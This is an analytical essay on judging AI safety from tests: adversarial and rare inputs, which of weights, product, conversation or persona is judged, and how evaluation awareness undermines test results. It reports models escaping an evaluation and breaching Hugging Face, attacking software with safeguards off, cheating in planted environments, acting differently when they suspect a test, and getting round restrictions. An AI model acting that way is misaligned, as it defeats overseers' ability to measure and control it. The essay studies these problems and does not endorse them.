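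This standard excludes the all-zeros hash and most jailbreaks that only a laboratory could produce. The inputs it keeps are the hardest to test. A developer cannot safely test whether an AI would take over a data centre by giving it a real chance to do so. Other inputs cannot be produced yet, such as proof that someone has cured cancer or the factors of RSA-2048. As AIs become more capable, there are fewer situations in which a mistake would do no harm. For example, even interviewing an AI would be risky if it could manipulate people through conversation.

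In a later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith points out that image classifiers make mistakes on doctored pictures that would fool no human, yet work well enough for many real uses, including on pictures unlike those in their training. They don't have to agree with people about every conceivable image. Similarly, he thinks an AI with strange motives could be safe if those motives lead to safe behaviour in the situations it meets.

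He also complains that pessimists treat bizarre behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat long stretches of good behaviour on unfamiliar inputs as evidence that it is easier than they thought. He argues that both should count. That is fair, but the two need not count equally. Good behaviour is weak evidence of alignment if the model would behave well whether or not it was aligned, just as a swindler who is after a fortune will repay a small loan.

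Carlsmith defines safety relative to an environment and a level of capability. A model that behaves well without internet access may not be safe with it, so a judgement that the model is safe no longer holds once its owner connects it. His standard also refers to the inputs a system will meet, which nobody can list in advance. Evaluators have to consider the inputs it might well meet instead, and much of the disagreement about odd inputs then becomes disagreement about how likely they are.

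### Odd failures as signs of a wrong concept

*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay from 2024, explains why a doctored photograph might matter even if nobody will ever send one. Training a classifier involves calculating how to adjust its weights to reduce its error on a picture. The same calculation can show how to adjust the picture to increase the error. If a tiny, carefully chosen change turns "bird" into "bicycle", the classifier has apparently learned a category other than "bird", one that contains most photographs of birds but leaves out some obvious birds and includes some obvious non-birds.

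The essay describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues in which random testing missed such a category. They trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3, in a space with many dimensions. After a million training examples, the network made no errors on ten million random test points. Yet the boundary it had learned was an ellipsoid that lay inside the inner sphere or outside the outer one along most of its axes, so the network would get some points on both spheres wrong. A person would have noticed much sooner that every point lay at one of two distances from the centre.

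Researchers disagree about what such failures mean. A picture that fools one network often fools others, which would be odd if the failures came from random quirks in each network, as some have guessed. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues propose instead that networks use real patterns in the pixels that people don't notice. They trained a network only on altered pictures with the wrong labels, such as birds altered to register as bicycles and labelled "bicycle", and it still did well on ordinary photographs. On this account, the network's categories are useful but different from ours.

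Some attempts to fix the problem have had encouraging results. Guy Gaziv and colleagues trained classifiers to resist small changes to pictures, then looked for larger changes that still fooled them. These larger changes also altered what people reported seeing when the pictures appeared for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of the same size had no effect on people. The changes measured at most 30 units on the researchers' scale, on which two ordinary photographs typically differ by about 130. The retrained classifiers had evidently come closer to human categories, and *Ironing Out the Squiggles* takes this as a clue that better methods may eventually remove the odd failures.

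Evidence from image classifiers may not apply to motives. A classifier could be sensitive to invisible pixel patterns because of how it processes images, and better image processing might then fix the problem. A model with a subtly wrong idea of honesty would be harder to repair. But the same question arises about the language model Claude. *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, a page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that some versions of Claude act to preserve their own harmlessness in some contexts, while other versions try to kill their operators in other contexts. It infers that Claude lacks simple, consistent versions of the motives its makers intended, but allows that Claude may only be playing roles.

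Carlsmith accepts part of this. He finds it quite plausible that current AIs have alien motives and will behave strangely on many realistic inputs. He also thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on such motives to restrain AIs smarter than people. He disagrees mainly about AIs of intermediate ability, where people can still limit the AIs' opportunities to do harm.

Whether a failure on an odd input should count against a system in ordinary use depends largely on what caused it. Suppose a classifier calls a picture "bird" whenever it contains enough sky, and a tester discovers this by pasting a budgerigar into a picture of a kitchen. The picture is artificial, but the same cause will produce failures on real photographs of pet birds indoors, so it is good evidence about natural pictures. A failure caused by a pattern of pixels that no camera ever records would be much weaker evidence.

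Optimisation can also make unnatural inputs common. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* considers a function that judges whether an action looks good and is right almost every time on natural inputs. If an AI searches an enormous number of possible actions for the one the function scores highest, it will tend to find the rare actions that the function overrates, even with no attacker involved. Weighting such a system's failures by how often they arise naturally would therefore be a serious mistake.

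The cause of a failure also matters for repairs. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *openai shares some alignment problems*, discusses models that get round their instructions and restrictions to finish a task. He thinks developers can make progress if they use each incident to find the underlying problem, but he compares patching only the latest symptom to sitting on a time bomb. A patch changes the system's behaviour on a few inputs, and its behaviour on inputs nobody has checked may be just as bad as before.

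### How far the comparison with people goes

People fail under manipulation too. Interrogators have extracted false confessions from innocent suspects, and fraudsters talk careful people out of their savings. We don't usually conclude that such a suspect was a liar all along. So it seems unfair to call a model dishonest because a specialist found a paragraph that makes it lie.

This is persuasive as a point about character but less so as a point about safety, because attackers can treat a model in ways that they can't treat a person. They can try thousands of wordings on the same weights, starting afresh each time, while a person would remember the earlier attempts and become suspicious. Once a wording works, it may work on every running copy, whereas a fraudster who deceives one bank clerk still has to deceive the next.

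Banks don't rely only on their employees' character. Some require two employees to open a vault, because criminals could threaten or deceive one. The rule doesn't imply that either employee is dishonest. These banks treat their employees' vulnerability as a fact about the bank's security, and a company can treat a model's vulnerability to jailbreaks in the same way.

The comparison is also weaker for predicting untried cases. Carlsmith can be confident about Bob partly because he knows a great deal about people in general. When a person passes the bar exam, we can infer many abilities the exam didn't test, because we know what it usually takes for a person to pass. We have much less reason to infer those abilities when an AI passes. People are also fairly good at spotting nervousness and other signs of lying in each other, but we have no reason to expect an AI to show the same signs. Developers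 train AIs partly on human approval, so an AI may seem trustworthy because people rewarded it for seeming so.

However, a developer can test a model more thoroughly than anyone could test Bob, by running it on an enormous variety of harmless inputs, changing one detail at a time, and repeating the tests after each round of training. Carlsmith expects that AIs will soon undergo far more behavioural testing than people do, even people in positions of great trust. It is unclear whether the extra testing makes up for the lack of shared history, because all of it still uses inputs that are safe to try.

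### When nobody has decided the right answer

Some inputs may have no right answer, although the discussion so far has assumed that a grader could recognise a failure on any input. If someone gradually blends a photograph of a cat into one of a dog, people will disagree about the pictures in the middle, and a classifier that labels one of them "cat" has made no mistake. In the notation used earlier, the grader's verdict h(x, c) has no settled value for those contexts, so neither does the failure probability Q(c).

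A new situation can also leave the correct behaviour undecided. Suppose a company instructs its AI assistant to follow the finance director's orders. A year later, the director lets an AI agent send messages in her name, and the agent orders a payment that she hasn't seen. Nobody decided in advance whether obeying the agent counts as obeying her. An evaluator could ask the company now, but the answer would depend on whom the evaluator asked and how they described the case. That answer also played no part in training the assistant, so the evaluator could use it to judge whether the assistant's behaviour suits the company, but not whether the assistant learned its instructions badly.

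Under Hubinger's notion of acceptability, doing nothing of interest is always allowed, so an assistant that holds the payment and asks the director would pass whichever way the company ruled. The worst outcomes are also seldom ambiguous, since, as Carlsmith points out, sabotage, attacks on people and attempts to seize power would flagrantly violate most reasonable instructions. An evaluator can therefore often rule out some actions in an unfamiliar situation, even when nobody can say what the model should do.

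### What the verdict is for

People ask for verdicts on AI systems for different reasons, and an input that matters for one purpose can be irrelevant for another.

| Purpose | Rare but natural | New after a change | Adversarial | Never occurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting harm | By expected frequency and damage | By how likely the change is | By how often attackers will succeed | Ignore |
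| Certifying a product | Count, within the stated conditions of use | Test again after the change | Count, up to a stated strength of attack | Ignore |
| Ascribing character | Count as part of a pattern | Count heavily, since new options can expose motives | Count if the context doesn't supply the behaviour | Count, if anyone can establish the response |
| Assigning blame | Count if the developer could have foreseen it | Count if the change was foreseeable | Share between attacker and developer | Ignore, unless someone planted the behaviour |

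If a model misbehaves only when its context has an all-zeros hash, an insurer predicting next year's claims should ignore the flaw, and a regulator would have no reason to refuse a certificate. But someone who wants to know whether the model's good behaviour comes from good motives would find the flaw alarming, particularly if the bad behaviour were elaborate and purposeful. They might also wonder what other conditions would trigger misbehaviour. An engineer who put the flaw there on purpose would deserve blame even though no harm could ever result.

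The purposes can also conflict when an error is harmful but reveals almost nothing about motives. For example, an assistant that misreads a common date format may cause thousands of missed appointments. That error is important for forecasting harm and is a reason to withhold a certificate. How much blame the developer deserves depends on whether ordinary testing would have caught it.

Developers usually have to decide whether to release a system before anyone knows how often a failure would occur in use. For example, a company might shelve a public release planned for next month because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests.

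The company's concern would be unreliability, which depends on how often a model fails over some range of tests. A single freakish input would not show that, so the company would not be applying the standard that every model fails. It also would not need to show that the model had bad motives or would harm a particular number of customers. A company can roughly estimate what it would lose by delaying a release, while a capable model acting outside its permissions could do damage that nobody can undo. Because that damage could be so much worse than a delay, a pattern of failures in tests can justify holding a model back even if the tests differ somewhat from real use. Concluding that the weights are unsafe in every product would take more evidence, because a version with fewer tools and tighter permissions might never encounter the situations in which the tested one overstepped.

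## What is being judged when the same weights run in different contexts

One set of weights can simultaneously serve as a homework helper, a coding agent with access to a company's servers, and a fictional boyfriend in a companion app. These products may fail at very different rates, so anyone who calls "the model" safe or unsafe has to say what they are judging.

### Five things to judge

Suppose a pharmacy chain rents a model from an AI company and builds an assistant for its customers. An evaluator could judge any of the following:

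- The weights, which are the same in every product that uses this version of the model.
- The weights with the pharmacy's system prompt, which might tell the model to discuss only medicines.
- The whole product, including the tool that looks up prescriptions, the filter that checks answers and the pharmacist who takes over difficult cases.
- One running conversation, such as the forty messages a customer exchanges with the assistant one evening.
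- A persona, which is a character the model adopts. The pharmacy might call its persona Rosie and describe her as cheerful and reassuring.

The weights, the product and a single conversation can each deserve a different verdict. If the model recommends a dangerous dose and the filter stops the answer, the weights have failed but the product has not. If a customer persuades the assistant to play a reckless doctor, that conversation may be dangerous even though nearly all the others are fine. The remedies also differ, since the pharmacy can rewrite its system prompt in an afternoon but only the AI company can retrain the weights.

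### Which of them is the agent

Philosophers have been asking a related question, which is what people are talking to when they talk to a language model.

Murray Shanahan describes conversational AI as role play, in which a model may play a distribution of characters at once instead of one fixed character. He and two colleagues illustrated this in 2023 with the game of twenty questions. A model that claims to be thinking of an object may not have chosen one. If the player regenerates the model's last answer, the object may be a pencil one time and a teaspoon the next, and both may fit all the earlier answers.

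On this view, a model isn't dishonest because one of its characters lies, just as an actor isn't a murderer because he plays Macbeth. But an agent playing a villain can do real harm, such as deleting a company's files.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to virtual entities, each tied to the memory of one conversation. According to Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026), he rejects the model itself because it is an abstract function, does not change during a conversation, and behaves very differently in different contexts. He rejects the hardware because one reply may come from a computer in New York and the next from one in Texas, and each computer also handles many other conversations. That leaves the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the computing happens. But some services switch models partway through a conversation,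 for example when a question needs more reasoning, and Chalmers thinks the user is still talking to the same entity after the switch.

Beckmann and Butlin disagree. They count two minds when one model takes over a conversation from another. A model stores numbers for each token it reads or writes and uses them to produce later tokens. A different model cannot use those numbers, so it has to reread the conversation and compute its own. In one experiment they cite, Claude was writing a line to rhyme with "grab it", and its internal activity represented "rabbit" before the line began. If another model took over after the first two words, it would receive the words but not the plan, and might end the line differently. Whoever is right about minds, an evaluator who tests only one of the two models has not tested the conversation that customers will have.

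They also argue that personas might be what we should count. They cite work by Lu and colleagues, who had three open models play 275 characters and recorded the models' internal activity. Much of the variation in that activity fell along a few dimensions. Four dimensions accounted for 70% of it in Gemma 2 27B, although it took nineteen in Llama 3.3 70B. The main dimension ran from roles such as teacher and librarian to ones such as ghost and demon.

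Beckmann and Butlin then took a conversation that had gradually led the model Qwen 3 32B to claim it was conscious. They asked "who are you?" ten times, and each time the model called itself a "ghost in the machine". They then shifted the stored numbers for its earlier replies about 15% towards the assistant end of that dimension, without changing the text of the conversation. When they asked again, the model called itself a "language model" all ten times. Ten answers from one model are only preliminary evidence, but they suggest that a persona can have an identifiable cause inside the model.

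A persona can also disappear while the product keeps running. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, describes Paul, an always-on assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.5. After repeated automated status checks, the agent stopped answering as Paul and began to refer to Paul as someone else, so a verdict on Paul would no longer have covered it. In follow-up experiments that removed the system-level instructions establishing the persona, a single automated check could make the agent abandon it. Even after normal conversation resumed, only one of 18 such agents still spoke as the persona, compared with all 17 that had kept the instructions. Some of the agents that had lost the persona chatted so normally that a user might not have noticed.

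For a safety verdict, the useful part of Chalmers's account is the mechanics of LLMs, because they determine which replies a test covers. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that Chalmers concentrates on these mechanics and neglects the question of experience. Evaluators can judge a conversation for one purpose and the weights for another, as long as they say which they mean.

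### The argument from shared weights

Chalmers rejects the model partly because it behaves so differently in different contexts, and this may also be a reason not to judge weights at all.

Suppose the weights behind the pharmacy's assistant also run in a slimming company's app, where the system prompt includes an instruction never to discourage a customer. The pharmacy's assistant gives careful advice about diet pills, and the app gives dangerous advice. One argument is that the weights are neither safe nor unsafe, because either verdict would make one of the two behaviours hard to explain, and that we therefore learn nothing by testing them.

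A verdict on the weights can be a profile that lists kinds of context and gives the failure probability in each, rather than a single word that applies in every context. We describe the boiling point of water in a similar way. Water boils at 100°C at sea level and at about 71°C on top of Everest, so a full description gives a temperature for each air pressure. Similarly, the weights map each context to an output distribution, and both products use the same map but different parts of it.

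If different behaviour in different contexts ruled out judging the weights, it would also rule out judging products and conversations. The pharmacy's assistant may answer one customer well and another badly, and a single conversation may start well and end badly.

A profile shows why the same weights can have very different overall failure rates. Suppose the model gives dangerous advice once in a million answers in context A, ordinary use, and once in a hundred in context B, the slimming app. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat each as having a single failure probability. If B makes up a share p of all use, the overall failure rate is

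(1 − p) × 0.000001 + p × 0.01

When B is 0.01% of use, the overall failure rate is about two in a million, and half of the failures come from B. When B is half of use, the rate is about five in a thousand, or 2,500 times as high. The rate rises because the slimming app has become popular, even though the weights are the same.

An evaluator who reported only "two in a million" would give the slimming company no warning. With the profile, each buyer can work out the failure rate for its own mix of contexts. A regulator could also use the profile to check a limit. If the limit were one failure in 100,000 answers, these weights would meet it only while B made up less than about 0.09% of use.

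### People also vary from one situation to another

Psychologists and philosophers have had much the same argument about people. In 1973 John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 theology students, one at a time, to give a short talk in another building. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. Five of the eight students who thought they had time to spare offered help, but only one of the ten who thought they were late did. Some of the students were going to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, but they were not significantly more likely to help.

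The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used experiments like this one to defend situationism, the view that behaviour depends much more on the situation and much less on character than we usually think. Harman doubted that people have ordinary character traits. Doris accepted narrow traits, such as being brave when sailing in rough weather with friends, but saw little evidence for broad ones such as bravery.

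In an influential 1995 reply, Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda argued that a person's character shows in a stable pattern of "if this happens, then I do that". Their evidence included observations of children at a summer camp. One child might become aggressive when an adult warned him but not when other children teased him, while another did the opposite. The two could be equally aggressive on average, yet each child's pattern tended to recur over the summer. A camp counsellor who knew these patterns could predict the children's behaviour better than one who knew only the averages.

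The profile of a set of weights is an if-then pattern of this kind. Darley and Batson observed each student only once, so they couldn't tell whether a student who hurried past would have stopped if he'd had more time. An evaluator can run the same weights in both conditions.

But Mischel and Shoda's reply works because a few kinds of situation, such as teasing and warnings, predict a good deal about how a child will behave. If a child's reaction to teasing depended on the exact words, the counsellor's knowledge would be much less useful. Likewise, knowing how a model behaves in some contexts is less useful the more its behaviour varies among contexts that look alike.

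### How much small changes matter

For some small models, the probability of failure varies enormously between paraphrases of the same request. Angell and colleagues took 309 harmful requests from StrongREJECT and had another model, Grok-3, write 25 plain paraphrases of each, with no attempt at a jailbreak. They then estimated the failure probability of every version by importance sampling, a way of measuring probabilities too small to observe directly.

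Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated 1.3 in ten million chance of giving a harmful answer to a request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. When the request was reworded to ask for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances", the estimate was 28%, about two million times as high. Phi-4 had an estimated five in a trillion chance of failing on a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. For a paraphrase that used the word "belittle", the estimate was 1.5 in a thousand.

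These examples show the worst of 25 paraphrases, so a typical paraphrase would have made less difference. The smallest estimates are hard to check, because at a failure rate of five in a trillion an evaluator would need about 200 billion answers to expect one failure. The large estimates are better supported, because harmful answers did appear sooner when Angell and colleagues directly sampled answers to the paraphrases with the highest estimates.

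A profile that gave a single failure probability for "requests for help spreading hatred" would therefore be badly misleading for Llama. It would be better to report the range over many paraphrases, or the share of paraphrases with a failure probability above, say, 1%. The variation between paraphrases also makes the profile a less complete answer to the argument from shared weights. The weights can be judged by context, but dividing contexts by topic alone may not predict much.

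System prompts may have a more regular effect. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt. They wanted to know whether a prompt that led to more refusals made a model better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, or just more inclined to refuse. Similarly, turning up an airport scanner's sensitivity catches more knives but also stops more people with belt buckles, while a better scanner could catch more knives without stopping more of those people.

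They separated the two effects with signal detection theory. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, and F the share of safe requests that it refuses. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. A higher d′ means the model's refusals better separate unsafe requests from safe ones, and a lower c means the model refuses more readily.

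All 13 models refused more readily when the system prompt emphasised refusing than when it emphasised answering. The average c was 0.302 with the refusing prompts and 0.553 with the answering prompts. At these values, a model with a d′ of 2.4, close to the study's averages, would refuse about 82% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones with the refusing prompts, and about 74% and 4% with the answering prompts.

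The d′ values depended much more on the model than on the prompt. Averages for different kinds of prompt included 2.25 and 2.46, and more precise instructions made no reliable difference. This suggests that a model's ability to separate safe from unsafe requests depends largely on its weights, while whoever writes the system prompt partly controls how readily it refuses. An evaluator might then measure d′ once and expect roughly the same value across many products built on that model.

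The evidence for the strongest models is limited. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests each, compared with 850 for the other ten models. Their prompts also emphasised one priority at a time, whereas real system prompts usually combine several priorities with documents and tool results.

Personas can have less consistent effects. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), a prompt that cast the model as a "Safety Monitor" raised its refusal rate for attacks on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%. But *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that models with assigned personas were at first more likely both to follow harmful requests and to refuse harmless ones. A general change in how readily the models refused would not explain both. As the conversations went on, the models refused more of the harmful requests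 and behaved more like models without personas, so a test that ended after one message would have overstated the lasting difference.

Products also wrap models in other software, often called a scaffold, which may divide up a task, call tools or combine several answers. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and through three scaffolds. On average, two scaffolds made almost no difference. The third, which split each question into pieces for separate model calls and combined the results, lowered safety scores by 7.3 percentage points.

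That average hid opposite effects on different models. On a benchmark for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the question-splitting scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. A company that used the Llama 4 result to predict the effect on Opus would have been wrong.

Some of this may come from how the benchmarks work. The scaffold dropped the multiple-choice options from most of the separate calls, and Gringras found that even without the scaffold, switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions could change scores by about 5 to 20 points. The two formats also used different scoring methods. Gringras concludes that developers need to test each configuration. That is sensible for a product about to go on sale, but nobody can test every future configuration. If evaluators find the detail that caused a change,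 such as the missing options, they can look for it elsewhere.

### What a test without safeguards shows about a product

Evaluators sometimes remove a product's safeguards. In September 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, attacked software without authorisation in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. What does this show about the product OpenAI released?

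It is evidence about how the weights behave in the situations AISI simulated. By itself it says much less about the product, because OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block such attacks, as AISI acknowledged according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The safeguards may mask the disposition, like the packing around a fragile glass. To estimate how often the product would carry out such an attack, an evaluator needs two probabilities:

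P(attack succeeds) = P(model attempts it) × P(safeguards fail to stop it, given an attempt)

If the model attempted an attack in one job in 100 and the safeguards missed one attempt in 1,000, an attack would get through in one job in 100,000. AISI's test did not measure how often the safeguards miss attempts. Its results on attempts apply to the scenarios it built, and AISI warned that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. CyberScoop reported AISI as saying that the conditions of an earlier cyber test do not reflect how the public gets access to these models.

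The result still matters to OpenAI's customers, because it shows how much they may be relying on the safeguards. A filter that misses some attacks is tolerable if the model almost never attempts one, but much less so if it often does. The result also matters to developers, because they run models in settings the public never sees. For example, the AI agents that breached the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026 had broken out of one of OpenAI's internal evaluations.

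OpenAI, by contrast, reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks. Sol is one of the earlier models that AISI had found less prone to attacks. OpenAI was judging its own product, and it acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can show. Still, both results could be right, because Astra might behave better than Sol in routine coding and worse when its job is to break into something. If so, replacing Sol with Astra would make some products safer and others more dangerous.

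A later AISI test shows how much the surroundings can contribute to a result. In December 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in every run they completed. The safeguards were off again, the network had no security staff to respond, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The test shows what the weights can do under those conditions, but not that customers could use the released product to break into a company that watches its network.

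### Identical copies fail together

Shared weights make testing more useful in one respect. Copies of a model's weights are identical, so a test of one copy is a test of them all in the same context. A crash test of one car, by comparison, applies to other cars only if the factory builds them alike. If the pharmacy discovers that its assistant confuses micrograms with milligrams, every company that uses those weights to discuss medicines has a reason to check its own product.

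The drawback is that the copies' failures are correlated. Suppose three hospital pharmacists check each prescription, and each misses 1% of the dangerous ones. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one dangerous prescription in a million.

Now suppose the hospital replaces them with three copies of one model, which all read the same text. The model also misses 1% of dangerous prescriptions, but it could be brittle or erratic in the sense described earlier. A brittle model might miss every prescription written in micrograms, which make up 1% of the dangerous ones. All three copies would then miss the same prescriptions, and the extra checks would catch nothing more. If the model is erratic, the copies sample their answers separately, so all three would miss the same dangerous prescription only once in a million.

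If Q(c) is the chance that one copy misses dangerous prescription c, then

P(all three miss) = the average of Q(c)³ over dangerous prescriptions

The average of Q(c) is 1% in both cases, but the chance that all three copies miss is 10,000 times as high for the brittle model. The hospital can tell the two apart by giving one copy the same prescriptions many times. If it keeps making mistakes on the same prescriptions, more copies won't help.

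Giving each copy a different system prompt might make their mistakes less alike, but if Gupta and Tanwisuth's results extend to this task, the prompts would mostly change how readily the copies raise an alarm. Using different models may work better, although they can share weaknesses. For example, a picture doctored to fool one image classifier often fools others. If a thousand hospitals rely on the same weights, a drug company that switches its labels to micrograms could cause the same mistake in all of them in the same week.

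## Whether behaviour in a test carries over to real use

An evaluator can test the exact product a company will sell, with the same weights, system prompt and tools, and still get the wrong failure rate. The result carries over to real use only if the model doesn't respond to any difference between the test and real use. Most differences, such as the day of the week, are harmless, but some aren't. For years, Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests because their software detected laboratory conditions and turned the pollution controls fully on.

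As before, the overall failure rate in use is the sum of D(c) × Q(c), each context's share of use times its failure probability. A test has some other mix of contexts, T(c), so it measures

sum over all c of T(c) × Q(c)

The failure probability Q(c) is the same in both sums, because the same weights and settings give the same output distribution for the same text, whether or not anyone is testing. The two rates can therefore differ only because the contexts do. The test may contain too many contexts of one kind and too few of another, or nearly every test context may contain some clue that it is a test, which the model may respond to. An evaluator who knows the true proportions can correct a bad mix by reweighting the results, but this can't remove the effect of a clue that appears in every test context, because there are no results without the clue to reweight.

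### Tests made of hard cases

OpenAI has long tested new models on its Challenging Prompts, real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) compared the results with the models' behaviour after release. GPT-5.4 gave an unacceptable answer to 6.7% of the challenging prompts about sexual content. In ordinary ChatGPT conversations, the rate was about 0.11%, roughly one-sixtieth as high.

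OpenAI doesn't present the 6.7% as a forecast. Hard prompts also don't reliably show which of two models will do worse in use. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on challenging prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. On extremism, neither model failed any challenging prompt, yet the rate in use rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000. Prompts of this kind show how a new model performs where its predecessors failed, but the new model may make different mistakes elsewhere.

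### Measuring evaluation awareness

The simplest way to check whether a model can recognise a test is to show it transcripts and ask which ones come from tests. Researchers often score the answers by AUROC, the probability that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Scores range from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect judgement. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues tried this on 37 open models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026). Twenty-four did better than guessing, and the best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people.

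Some of these models had only learned to recognise the format of benchmark questions. On prompts that separated a benchmark's format from the purpose of the request, the best score fell to 0.622, and some models that had previously done well did no better than chance.

Researchers can also look for awareness of being tested while the model works. Many models write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before they answer, and a second model can search it for remarks such as "This appears to be a test." If the weights are available, researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that such probes could separate test prompts from real ones in all six open models it examined, with scores above 0.7.

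These methods can produce very different results for the same model. When Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work on standard tests, it classified at least 98.9% of them as tests. Yet while doing the work, it mentioned being in an alignment test in 26.8% of runs on tests for scheming, 1.2% of runs on tests for cheating, and no runs on tests of ability. A model may recognise a test when asked but not think about it otherwise, or it may think about it without writing it down.

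Models have become much more likely to write that they are being tested. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported that the rate of such statements rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. A year later, Apollo found them in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). At Astra's highest setting, the figure was 50.6%. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

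In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic uses a stricter measure. Investigators examine the model's internal activity, and a judge decides whether treating the situation as a test affected a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it did in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. It criticises the card for not stating whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

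Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, each generation of models is better at detecting made-up data, inconsistent replies from tools, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular response. A test that seemed realistic to one model may therefore look artificial to the next, and this trend may be hard to reverse.

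### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model could recognise every test and behave exactly as it would otherwise. Anthropic asks Claude to do this. If a model does behave better when it recognises a test, the size of the error depends on how often that happens. Let r be the failure rate in the test and a the share of runs in which the model recognises it. As with the single contexts discussed earlier, the failure rate in the unaware runs can't exceed the average divided by their share of the total, which is r / (1 − a). Suppose Astra recognised Apollo's tests only in the 50.6% of runs where it said so. Its failure rate when unaware would then be at most about twice the measured rate. But if it recognised 99% of the tests and often kept quiet about it, the rate when unaware could be 100 times the measured one. So the bound is useful only if evaluators can rule out a lot of silent awareness,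 which is the part they find hardest to measure. (It also assumes that the unaware runs resemble real use in other ways.)

Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way, because Astra was highly aware of being tested and the testing lasted three days. In another case, an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that many evaluations share this weakness, so combining them adds little assurance.

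To find out whether awareness of a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers need to vary that awareness and keep the task the same. They can't find out just by comparing runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. An obvious trap is easy to recognise and easy to avoid, so awareness and good behaviour could go together even if neither caused the other.

One way to check whether behaviour in a test carries over to real use is to tell the model that it is being tested and see whether it behaves differently. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with a planted opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line had much less effect on the previous version,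 Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, as it took a couple of days and used a single environment.

Nayan and colleagues tried something similar with harmful requests to 35 open models. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when it said that the situation was real. Because compliance fell in both cases, the added sentences may simply have made the models more cautious, and the drop under grading isn't clear evidence that they behave better when tested. Across the experiments, a model's skill at detecting tests was only weakly related to its tendency to behave differently in them, and both were only weakly related to how easily it could be controlled from inside. An awareness score alone is therefore a poor guide to how far to distrust a test.

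Other researchers edit the chain of thought, adding or removing remarks about being tested. In the 2025 study by Apollo and OpenAI, this changed how often models took covert actions. In a later study of open models, it had at most small effects on their answers, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). The same paper cites evidence that what models learned about evaluations in training can make them behave more safely in tests even when they never mention a test, an effect that editing their remarks would miss.

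Researchers can also suppress the internal activity associated with tests. Hua and colleagues first trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, so they knew what behaviour the method should reveal. Adjusting the model's internal activity then made it behave in the test as it did with real users. When Anthropic suppressed such activity in Claude Opus 4.6, the model cooperated somewhat more with misuse and harmful system prompts, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. This could mean that Opus behaves worse when it doesn't suspect a test. But Anthropic points out that suspecting a test may be part of how the model detects suspicious requests, including real ones. In that case, suppressing that activity made the model behave worse than it would in real use.

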